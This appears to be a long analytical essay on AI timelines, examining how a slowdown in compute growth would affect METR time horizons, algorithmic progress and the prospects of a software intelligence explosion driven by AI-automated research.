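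On that measure, 80,000 Hours' weights imply only a modest decline through 2035, so any collapse would have to come later. Assuming no major pause, the article puts roughly 40% on transformative AI within the next few years, 30% on its arriving later but before 2036, and 30% on everything else. If the first period lasts until the end of 2029, the yearly chance is about 16% in that period and 11% in the next. The author says these weights can move by 25 percentage points from one day to the next, so the gap between 16% and 11% means little.

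The argument also assumes that the main obstacle to AGI is a shortage of effective compute. Patel's essay emphasises a different obstacle, the lack of continual learning. He argues that current models can't keep improving on the job as a new employee does, and he sees no obvious way to change that. He gives even odds that AI will learn on the job as well as a human by 2032, which is after he expects compute to stop growing. If AGI needs a new idea, people could find it in any year they look for it. The yearly probability of AGI would then fall sharply only if finding the idea, or making it work, needs growing compute.

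Aschenbrenner and Patel's arguments also depend on the slowdown arriving roughly when they expect, and warnings of this kind have a mixed record. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012, or grown about elevenfold a year. Ryan Carey, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out that most of the growth came from larger budgets. He reasoned that even companies as large as Google and Amazon could hardly sustain it beyond about 2021. His colleague Ben Garfinkel saw the report as a reason for pessimism, because recent progress had needed far more compute than people had realised and compute couldn't keep growing that fast.

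Carey was right that elevenfold growth in compute would end, but growth slowed to fivefold instead of leveling off. Progress stayed fast, and GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning models all came after his warning. The physical limits around 2030 are better documented than the budget limits of 2018 were, but slower growth still seems much more likely than a stop.

### Research when compute stops growing

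Researchers might also look for a different kind of progress if compute levelled off. A commenter on MTAIR's post raised this possibility in connection with the "bitter lesson", the observation that simple methods which exploit more compute have tended to beat methods that rely on human expertise. In MTAIR's model, the lesson is a reason to doubt hybrid systems, which combine statistical learning with rules that people design. The commenter wrote that using more compute would look less appealing after a levelling-off, and that researchers might find larger gains elsewhere.

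Some people think the field is already changing direction. In November 2025, Patel published an interview with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, titled "We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research". 80,000 Hours observes that a new source of progress has appeared every year or two. For example, when larger pretraining runs seemed to bring diminishing returns in 2024, laboratories began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason.

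That example shows that researchers can change direction quickly, but not that they can keep making progress without more compute. Reinforcement learning used only a tiny share of training compute in 2024 and now uses more than half. 80,000 Hours expects researchers to keep finding new sources of progress as long as computing power and research talent keep growing, so its observation doesn't cover what happens if compute levels off.

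A better reason to reject "never" is that constant compute still allows a great deal of research. If a laboratory's yearly compute has grown fivefold every year, its total compute to date is about 1.25 times what it used last year. If it then continues at last year's level, it will use that much again in 15 months, and eight times as much in ten years.

The total compute used for AI research, Davidson's ideal measure, therefore keeps growing even when the size of training runs doesn't. In the base example, if training runs stop growing after twenty more doublings, total research compute doubles another 6.3 times over the following century. This adds a 4.6% chance of HLMI, about half of it in the first ten years. The probability of HLMI is then no longer capped at 15.4%, but timelines are still very long.

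Researchers could shorten the delays by focusing on algorithmic efficiency, but they would have to be very successful to make up for the lost growth in compute. In the example with a gap of eight orders of magnitude, algorithms would have to improve 11-fold a year after year 3, instead of 2.8-fold, for HLMI to arrive on the original date. If researchers made algorithms only 26% more efficient each year, HLMI would still arrive, but after about 52 years.

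## A test case: AI time horizons under a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues applied this kind of arithmetic to the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, which researchers can measure. In November 2025 they argued that if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of task length halves too. A year of newer data can now be used to check this argument, because task length has been growing almost twice as fast as in the data they used.

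### What a time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A system's 50% time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing.

To find an AI agent's time horizon, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a large set of tasks. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeed. The agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter, because the agent is more reliable on shorter tasks.

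A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long an agent works on them. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

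From 2019 to 2025 the best systems' horizon doubled about every seven months.

### From compute to horizons

Write H for the 50% horizon, A for algorithmic efficiency and T for training compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute:

H = F(A × T).

If a 1% increase in effective compute raises the horizon by ε%, the growth rates are related by

g_H = ε (g_T + g_A).

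For algorithms they use the research equation in which experiment compute is the only input. In the long run it gives g_A = (λ/β) g_E. If a laboratory divides its compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both kinds grow at the same rate g, so

g_H = ε (1 + λ/β) g.

Between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's horizon and its research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. If g_H and g are constant, ε is constant too, and F is a power law. The horizon's growth rate is then a fixed multiple of compute's growth rate, so halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the horizon.

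The algebra is sound, but most of the conclusion comes from the assumption that algorithms depend on experiment compute alone. Compute and algorithmic efficiency would show the same steady trends if algorithms improved with time instead. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.5-fold. If the efficiency gain comes entirely from time, halving the growth of compute cuts the horizon's growth by only 28%. If it comes from both time and compute, with each doubling of compute adding 0.35 doublings of efficiency, the cut is 38%.

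Whitfill and colleagues considered the case where progress depends on researchers as well as compute. With their estimates for OpenAI, where staff grew 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small partly because compute also enlarges the final training run, while extra staff only help with research. With sustained threefold annual staff growth, the top of the range that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the slowdown would be about 38%. If hiring slowed along with compute, it would return to 50%.

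### A test on Llama and Qwen

If ε is constant, horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic scales should form a straight line for models that share the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues looked for such lines in two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods.

They ran METR's tasks only on the Llama models, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from scores on standard benchmarks. That gave 30 data points, each for one model on one benchmark. They then fitted lines with one shared slope and a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope accounted for 90.6% of the variation around those levels (R² = 0.906).

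The points flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text, which left the largest with less text for its size than an efficient run would use. When Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same prediction error, R² rose to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

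They don't regard the result as decisive and note that it fits any other model in which ε is constant. The result also tests only half of the argument. Comparing models within a family holds the algorithms fixed, so it can't show whether finding better algorithms takes more compute.

Whitfill and colleagues also use the slope to estimate algorithmic progress. They subtract the horizon growth that came from larger training runs and attribute the rest to algorithms, which they estimate became 3.5 times as efficient each year. Unlike most estimates, this one includes the later stages of training, but its 95% interval is wide, from about 2 to 37.

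### A month-long task in 2033

To forecast horizons, Whitfill and colleagues multiplied the projected growth of compute by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. They took the ratio from OpenAI alone, since it had the most data, and reconstructed its past compute partly from its tax filings. They used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported by *The Information*. After that, they assumed compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed computation would keep getting cheaper as fast as it had since 2018. On this path, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows.

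With a compute slowdown, AI would first do one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay for one-month tasks would be seven years. For one-week tasks at 50% reliability, it would be only about two years.

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the required growth remains when the slowdown begins. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the end of that year would be one year late, and one due at the end of 2031 would be four years late. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it takes longer to reach one month, and more of that growth happens during the slowdown.

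The delays become much longer if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. Whitfill and colleagues refitted those data with an ε that could fall as compute grows, which raised R² to 0.972. Under this fit, each doubling of the horizon needs a larger proportional increase in compute than the one before, and the one-week milestone is delayed by seven years instead of two. A more flexible curve always fits at least as well, so the higher R² is weak evidence that ε is falling.

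### Did compute speed up as well?

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is 3.3 doublings a year, compared with 1.7 at the seven-month pace. If the proportionality holds, compute's logarithmic growth rate should also have nearly doubled, from fivefold a year to about 23-fold.

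Nothing close to that happened. With spending rising and computation getting cheaper, Anthropic's compute has grown roughly sixfold a year and OpenAI's 4.5-fold. Some of that compute serves customers, so compute for experiments could in principle have grown faster than the total. But with training runs growing fivefold a year and the values of ε and λ/β above, experiment compute would have to grow about 39-fold a year to produce the new pace. OpenAI couldn't have made up the difference by diverting compute from its final training runs, which used only about a tenth of its research spending in 2024.

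More direct evidence comes from Anthropic. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that the company's progress has sped up about twofold, but the growth of its training compute has not. In the first version of the post, six days earlier, he made the broader claim that "compute growth hasn't accelerated". The narrower claim is compatible with faster growth in experiment compute, which is the input that matters for algorithmic progress in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

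The comparison between seven months and 3.6 is less clean than it looks, though, because the two figures partly describe different periods. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update from January, gives these doubling times:

| Models included | Original tasks | Tasks as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

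A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is what the original tasks already showed for models since 2024. So the trend had probably sped up before Whitfill and colleagues published, but a single straight line through 2019–2025 didn't show the change. This is further evidence against the proportionality, because training compute didn't start growing correspondingly faster in 2024, and the computing power of newly sold AI chips was growing more slowly by then than in 2023.

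### Changed tasks

Some of the acceleration comes from changes in how METR measures time horizons. In January METR raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer. The estimated time horizons for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the others take. The November update added even longer tasks.

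Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always be equally hard, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best systems passed through this easier range between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had a horizon of an hour. This may explain much of their rapid progress in 2023 and 2024.

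But this can't explain the later growth, all of which lies above the easy stretch. Horizons rose from one hour in early 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, doubling every four to five months. The timing of the human testers isn't a promising explanation either. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), allowing for failed attempts and uncertain human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could, however, move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to better people, a bias that remains untested.

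### Reinforcement learning

The timing better fits the turn to reinforcement learning in 2024. This kind of training works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can for METR's tasks. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

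A model that includes only total training compute doesn't capture such a change. Suppose reinforcement learning went from 1% of a laboratory's training compute to 50% in two years, while the total grew fivefold a year. The compute spent on reinforcement learning would have grown about 35-fold a year. If the early returns were high, horizons could have grown much faster than total compute for a while. A shift this large can't be repeated, because a share of 50% can at most double. If this explanation is right, the proportionality failed during the shift and may hold again afterwards, probably with a doubling time longer than 3.6 months.

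The blogger nostalgebraist notes in a 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that, on Epoch AI's index of general capability, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic's speedup could be the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

Pretraining doesn't seem to have caused the earlier acceleration in time horizons. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how well 13 OpenAI models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. The prediction error fell slowly from 2022 until February 2026, then about seven times faster. By February 2026, time horizons had already been growing quickly for two years.

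The late improvement may be a delayed effect of compute. The commenter gw guesses (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then used the computing capacity and research ideas that had built up. If so, horizons could follow compute over several years but diverge widely from it in any single year.

### AI-assisted research

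AI systems now also do part of the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's investigators found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed most of the speedup to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

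AI assistance can't have caused the 2024 break, because AI agents were still poor researchers then. It is more likely to have kept the pace high since late 2025, after the easiest gains from reinforcement learning had gone. But nostalgebraist's explanation could also account for that period, and the public data are too sparse to choose between the two. AI labour has no effect in Whitfill and colleagues' model, because research labour isn't an input. They say the model stops being accurate if compute stops limiting research on algorithms.

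### What is left of the proportionality

The assumption of a fixed ratio between doublings of compute and doublings of the time horizon looks wrong. With training compute growing fivefold a year, each doubling of compute came with about 0.74 doublings of the horizon when horizons doubled every seven months, and with about 1.4 at the recent, faster pace. The flattening among the Llama and Qwen models suggests falling returns to compute, which would lengthen the delays, but recent horizon growth shows no such slowdown. If returns are rising instead, the estimated delays are too long, as Whitfill and colleagues point out.

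Although something other than faster compute growth sped up the growth of time horizons, a compute slowdown could still slow it. If horizon growth stayed proportional to compute growth at the new ratio, halving compute growth would return the horizon doubling time to about seven months. Nobody has been able to test the effect of a slowdown, because the one in OpenAI's projections is still more than a year away.

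A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings above 27 hours. Those doublings would take about nine months at the recent pace and a year and a half at the old one, so AI would reach the milestone between late 2027 and the middle of 2028 rather than in 2033. A slowdown that began in 2028 would hardly affect that date, but it could still delay the 80% milestone and longer tasks.

### Month-long software tasks and HLMI

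HLMI requires far more than a long time horizon on METR's tasks. Those tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and, until recently, answers that a program could score. The human completion times come from people new to the problem, who work more slowly than employees familiar with the project. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. It also found that agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result.

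METR's November tests included work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's capability index.

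In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure these horizons itself.

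A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If horizons on real work doubled every 3.6 months, they would close that gap in a year and a half, or in three years if slower compute growth halved the pace. But Naam finds the gap widening, which suggests that real work is improving more slowly than the benchmark. Whitfill and colleagues' argument about hard milestones then applies especially to HLMI, because HLMI has to include nearly all kinds of work, and the slowest-improving kinds will have the furthest to go when compute slows.

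## Could AI researchers improve algorithms without more hardware?

Under the compute rule, the chance of HLMI does not rise in a year when nobody trains a larger model. This assumption becomes hard to defend once AI systems can do AI research, because better algorithms would then let the same chips run more AI researchers, who could look for still better algorithms. Research labour could grow a thousandfold while C, the count of doublings, stayed at 70.

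AI systems could become able to do AI research before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives, because HLMI must also be able to do many other kinds of work, and because computers can often check the results of AI research.

### When the loop speeds up

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double algorithmic efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

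If each doubling instead requires only 50% more papers than the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. In theory, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, but physical limits would stop the growth before then. Eth and Davidson call such accelerating progress on fixed hardware a software intelligence explosion.

Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, so progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before. This is equivalent to r > 1, where r is the number of doublings of efficiency per doubling of the total research done.

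The research equation dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ leads to the same condition. At fixed hardware the number of AI researchers is proportional to A, so if they are the only input, A takes the place of E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β+λ).

The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

Eth and Davidson think efficiency might double every month or two once AI systems do all the research, compared with about every six months in 2025. The chips used to train a frontier model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so research labour would jump at the start. What happens next depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, the next three take 19, 12 and 8 days. If r is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress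 slows in this second case, but efficiency still grows about 30-fold in ten months, and the compute rule would count none of that growth.

### Estimates from human research

Eth and Davidson estimate r from the past, when people did the research, by comparing the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort. Most of their figures come from work by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
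|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. It is the median efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by the growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

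These figures leave out improvements in prompting and in the software around a model, and new abilities that don't show up as saved compute. Eth and Davidson think correcting for each omission could double r, and they estimate r at 1 to 4. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2, because hardware was growing throughout the period their data cover and may have caused some of the progress.

The cut from 1–4 to 0.5–2 is a judgement, and it looks too small. About half of the recent yearly gain in language models seems to have come from old inventions working better in larger training runs, and that half would disappear if runs stopped growing. Losing it would account for the whole cut, leaving no allowance for a shortage of experiments.

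Another obstacle is that a new frontier model takes months to train. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion rather than prevent one. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a laboratory can train its next model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the model better.

### Can labour replace chips?

Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to run 100 experiments a month and enough researchers to design 100. Doubling the number of researchers would not speed up progress unless they could improve on the experiments already planned. If they chose experiments so well that they learned twice as much from each one, progress could be twice as fast.

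Economists measure how easily labour and compute can replace each other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a firm that minimises its costs uses σ% more compute per worker. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If they are complements, adding labour to a fixed stock of chips can speed up research only up to a limit.

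The usual formula for the pace, with equal weights on compute K and labour L, is

(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

The table holds K at 1 and shows how many times faster research becomes as labour grows.

| σ | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | No ceiling |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | No ceiling |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
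| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which implies that extra labour alone could never make AI research more than about six times as fast. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson argues that this limit is implausibly low. Unlimited expert labour could run smaller tests, stop failing ones early and optimise every piece of software in the laboratory, options that a washing-machine factory lacks. The factory data also come from periods when the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas AI could multiply research labour by many powers of ten, and they reflect the effect of adding workers rather than making them smarter or faster.

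Davidson's best argument is that laboratories need more experiments, not necessarily more compute. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. But Davidson points out that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of that size because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of compute.

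This makes it unlikely that researchers strictly need frontier-sized tests. It is weaker evidence about whether they could make progress on fixed hardware, because the workforce grew and experiments got larger in absolute terms over that decade. If the most valuable improvements take the most compute to find, as Josephson argues, σ could still be low.

Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

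### Opposite answers from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute got cheaper relative to salaries, these companies used much more of it per employee. The size of that increase implies a σ of 2.58, which means labour and compute are strong substitutes.

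They then replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

Neither number deserves much confidence. The analysis has only 27 data points, one for each company and year, and many of the salaries and chip prices are estimates. Whitfill and Wu also lacked data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance. The equation then has research compute on one side and training compute on the other, and the two move together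 by assumption, so the close fit (R² = 0.98) is largely automatic.

The difference matters because σ changes the condition for an explosion:

- If σ is above 1, λ has to exceed β, as in the simple loop.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ times labour's weight in research has to exceed β.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, since human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

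### What happens if the loop fizzles

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, took the middle case, a σ of 1. OpenAI's growth in staff and compute after 2022 implies an r of about 0.95. They give compute about two-thirds of the weight in research, so only a third of r counts when hardware is fixed, or 0.32. (The earlier figure of 63% for compute's share of algorithmic progress at OpenAI put the two-thirds weight on labour. With the weight on compute, the share is about 87%.)

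An r of 0.32 rules out an explosion, but algorithms could still improve. The made-up project from earlier needs 10,000 times more effective compute than it has. Its hardware is fixed, and at first its algorithms triple in efficiency every year. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, it would reach its target after the following waits:

| β | Constant human research | AI research that grows with efficiency | The same, starting with 1,000 times the labour |
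|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 9,000 years | 720 years | 81 years |
| 0.5 | 180 years | 59 years | 20 years |
| 0.25 | 33 years | 20 years | 12 years |

If better algorithms also allow proportionally more useful experiments, as Davidson argues, the full r of 0.95 applies. With β = 1, the wait is then about 11 years, even without the initial jump in labour. This still counts as a fizzle because r is below 1, but the wait is close to the 8.4 years the project would need if efficiency kept tripling every year. HLMI forecasts therefore depend more on what counts as a useful experiment than on whether r is slightly above or below 1.

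Ho and Whitfill consider all these estimates shaky. Counts of published papers, another measure of research effort, gave central values of r above 1 for vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but with wide uncertainty. Records from AI companies omit the academic research those companies build on, and including it would probably raise r.

### A threshold of 15%

Cunningham and colleagues analyse, without choosing a value for σ, a loop in which more capable models speed up research, which improves algorithms, which makes models more capable. With compute and human labour held constant, progress accelerates if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the return to research, the proportional gain in research effort from one more point of capability, and the capability points gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency.

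They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute adds about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capability index, and they assume efficiency gains count the same as extra compute. Each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, which is a gain of 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so they conclude that AI progress was not yet accelerating on its own. They also think the gain per point is probably rising.

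The answer depends heavily on the return to research. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate listed, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to 7%, which the reported 9% would exceed. At the lowest estimate, 1.5-fold a year, the threshold is 42%.

Even a loop that passes the threshold could soon stall. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI systems can improve only one of them. Making that process a thousand times as efficient wouldn't quite double overall efficiency, because the other process would still use as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect brief spurts of growth like this because AI systems are better at problems whose answers are easy to check.

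They also distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that produce economic value and are needed for HLMI. The narrow abilities could start improving faster on fixed hardware without the broad ones doing so, for instance if practical work depends on scarce data.

### Models with labour and compute

Davidson had already combined these forces in his 2023 compute-centric framework. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* explains that the framework ranks every AI system by the effective compute needed to train it. An important input is the gap between a system that can automate 20% of the economy's tasks and one that can automate all of them. As AI crosses that gap, it takes over more of the research on software and chips.

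The framework uses compute to train models, run experiments and run AI workers. Slower compute growth therefore slows progress in all three ways, but AI labour can make up part of the loss, and software keeps improving. The framework originally forecast AGI in 2040. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), newer data on compute and algorithms move its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson and Houlden (2025) study the fixed-hardware case in more detail in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

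The AI Futures Model separates coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Automated coding lets a laboratory set up experiments faster, but this helps less and less once chips are scarce. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it can speed up progress even when the number of experiments is fixed. In 38% of simulations with one author's settings, improvements in taste alone make progress accelerate once AI does all the research. In the median case they don't, and each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before.

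In the model, ten times more experiment compute raises research effort by a factor of about 2.5, so a sudden tenfold cut would slow algorithmic progress to 40% of its former pace. The forecasters' median date for a superhuman coder is December 2031, about five years later than in their previous model. About one year of that delay came from projecting slower growth in compute and staff, and another year came from including experiment compute as an input. Most of the rest came from expecting less help from early AI researchers.

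Data from 2026 shift the forecast in the opposite direction. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, the model predicts fully automated coding in 2030 under the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, another of its authors. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is slightly shorter.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) divides human labour by the share of research that AI can't yet do, so automating 99% makes each person count as a hundred. It keeps compute as a separate input with diminishing returns. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers only the replacement of human labour by AI labour and leaves out compute bottlenecks, so it can't show whether research would speed up without more chips.

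### What AI researchers did in 2026

AI systems did a growing share of the leading laboratories' research in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of the companies' own figures. Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated that they had become 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

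None of these figures measures algorithmic progress directly, and writing eight times as much code doesn't produce eight times as many discoveries. METR's October assessment, which attributes most of Anthropic's recent speedup to AI, is a more direct measure. But Anthropic's compute was still growing fast, so the assessment can't show what AI researchers would achieve if that growth stopped.

The speedup is still a problem for the compute rule, because training compute didn't grow any faster, and under the rule a doubling of compute in 2026 counts for no more than one in 1996.

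Hardware limits AI labour because AI researchers and experiments both need chips. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. A laboratory can add both AI researchers and experiments while its total compute is growing, but if its stock of chips is fixed, running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments.

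A METR test on a small, fixed problem is closer to the fixed-hardware case. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that human programmers compete to train faster. Each 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending on AI and experiments. This is consistent with a fizzle, but a single run on a problem that people had already optimised heavily is weak evidence about research into new kinds of algorithms.

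Ho and Whitfill propose a more direct test, in which experimenters give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare their discoveries. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues were still asking laboratories to run this kind of experiment. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest surveying research managers on how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
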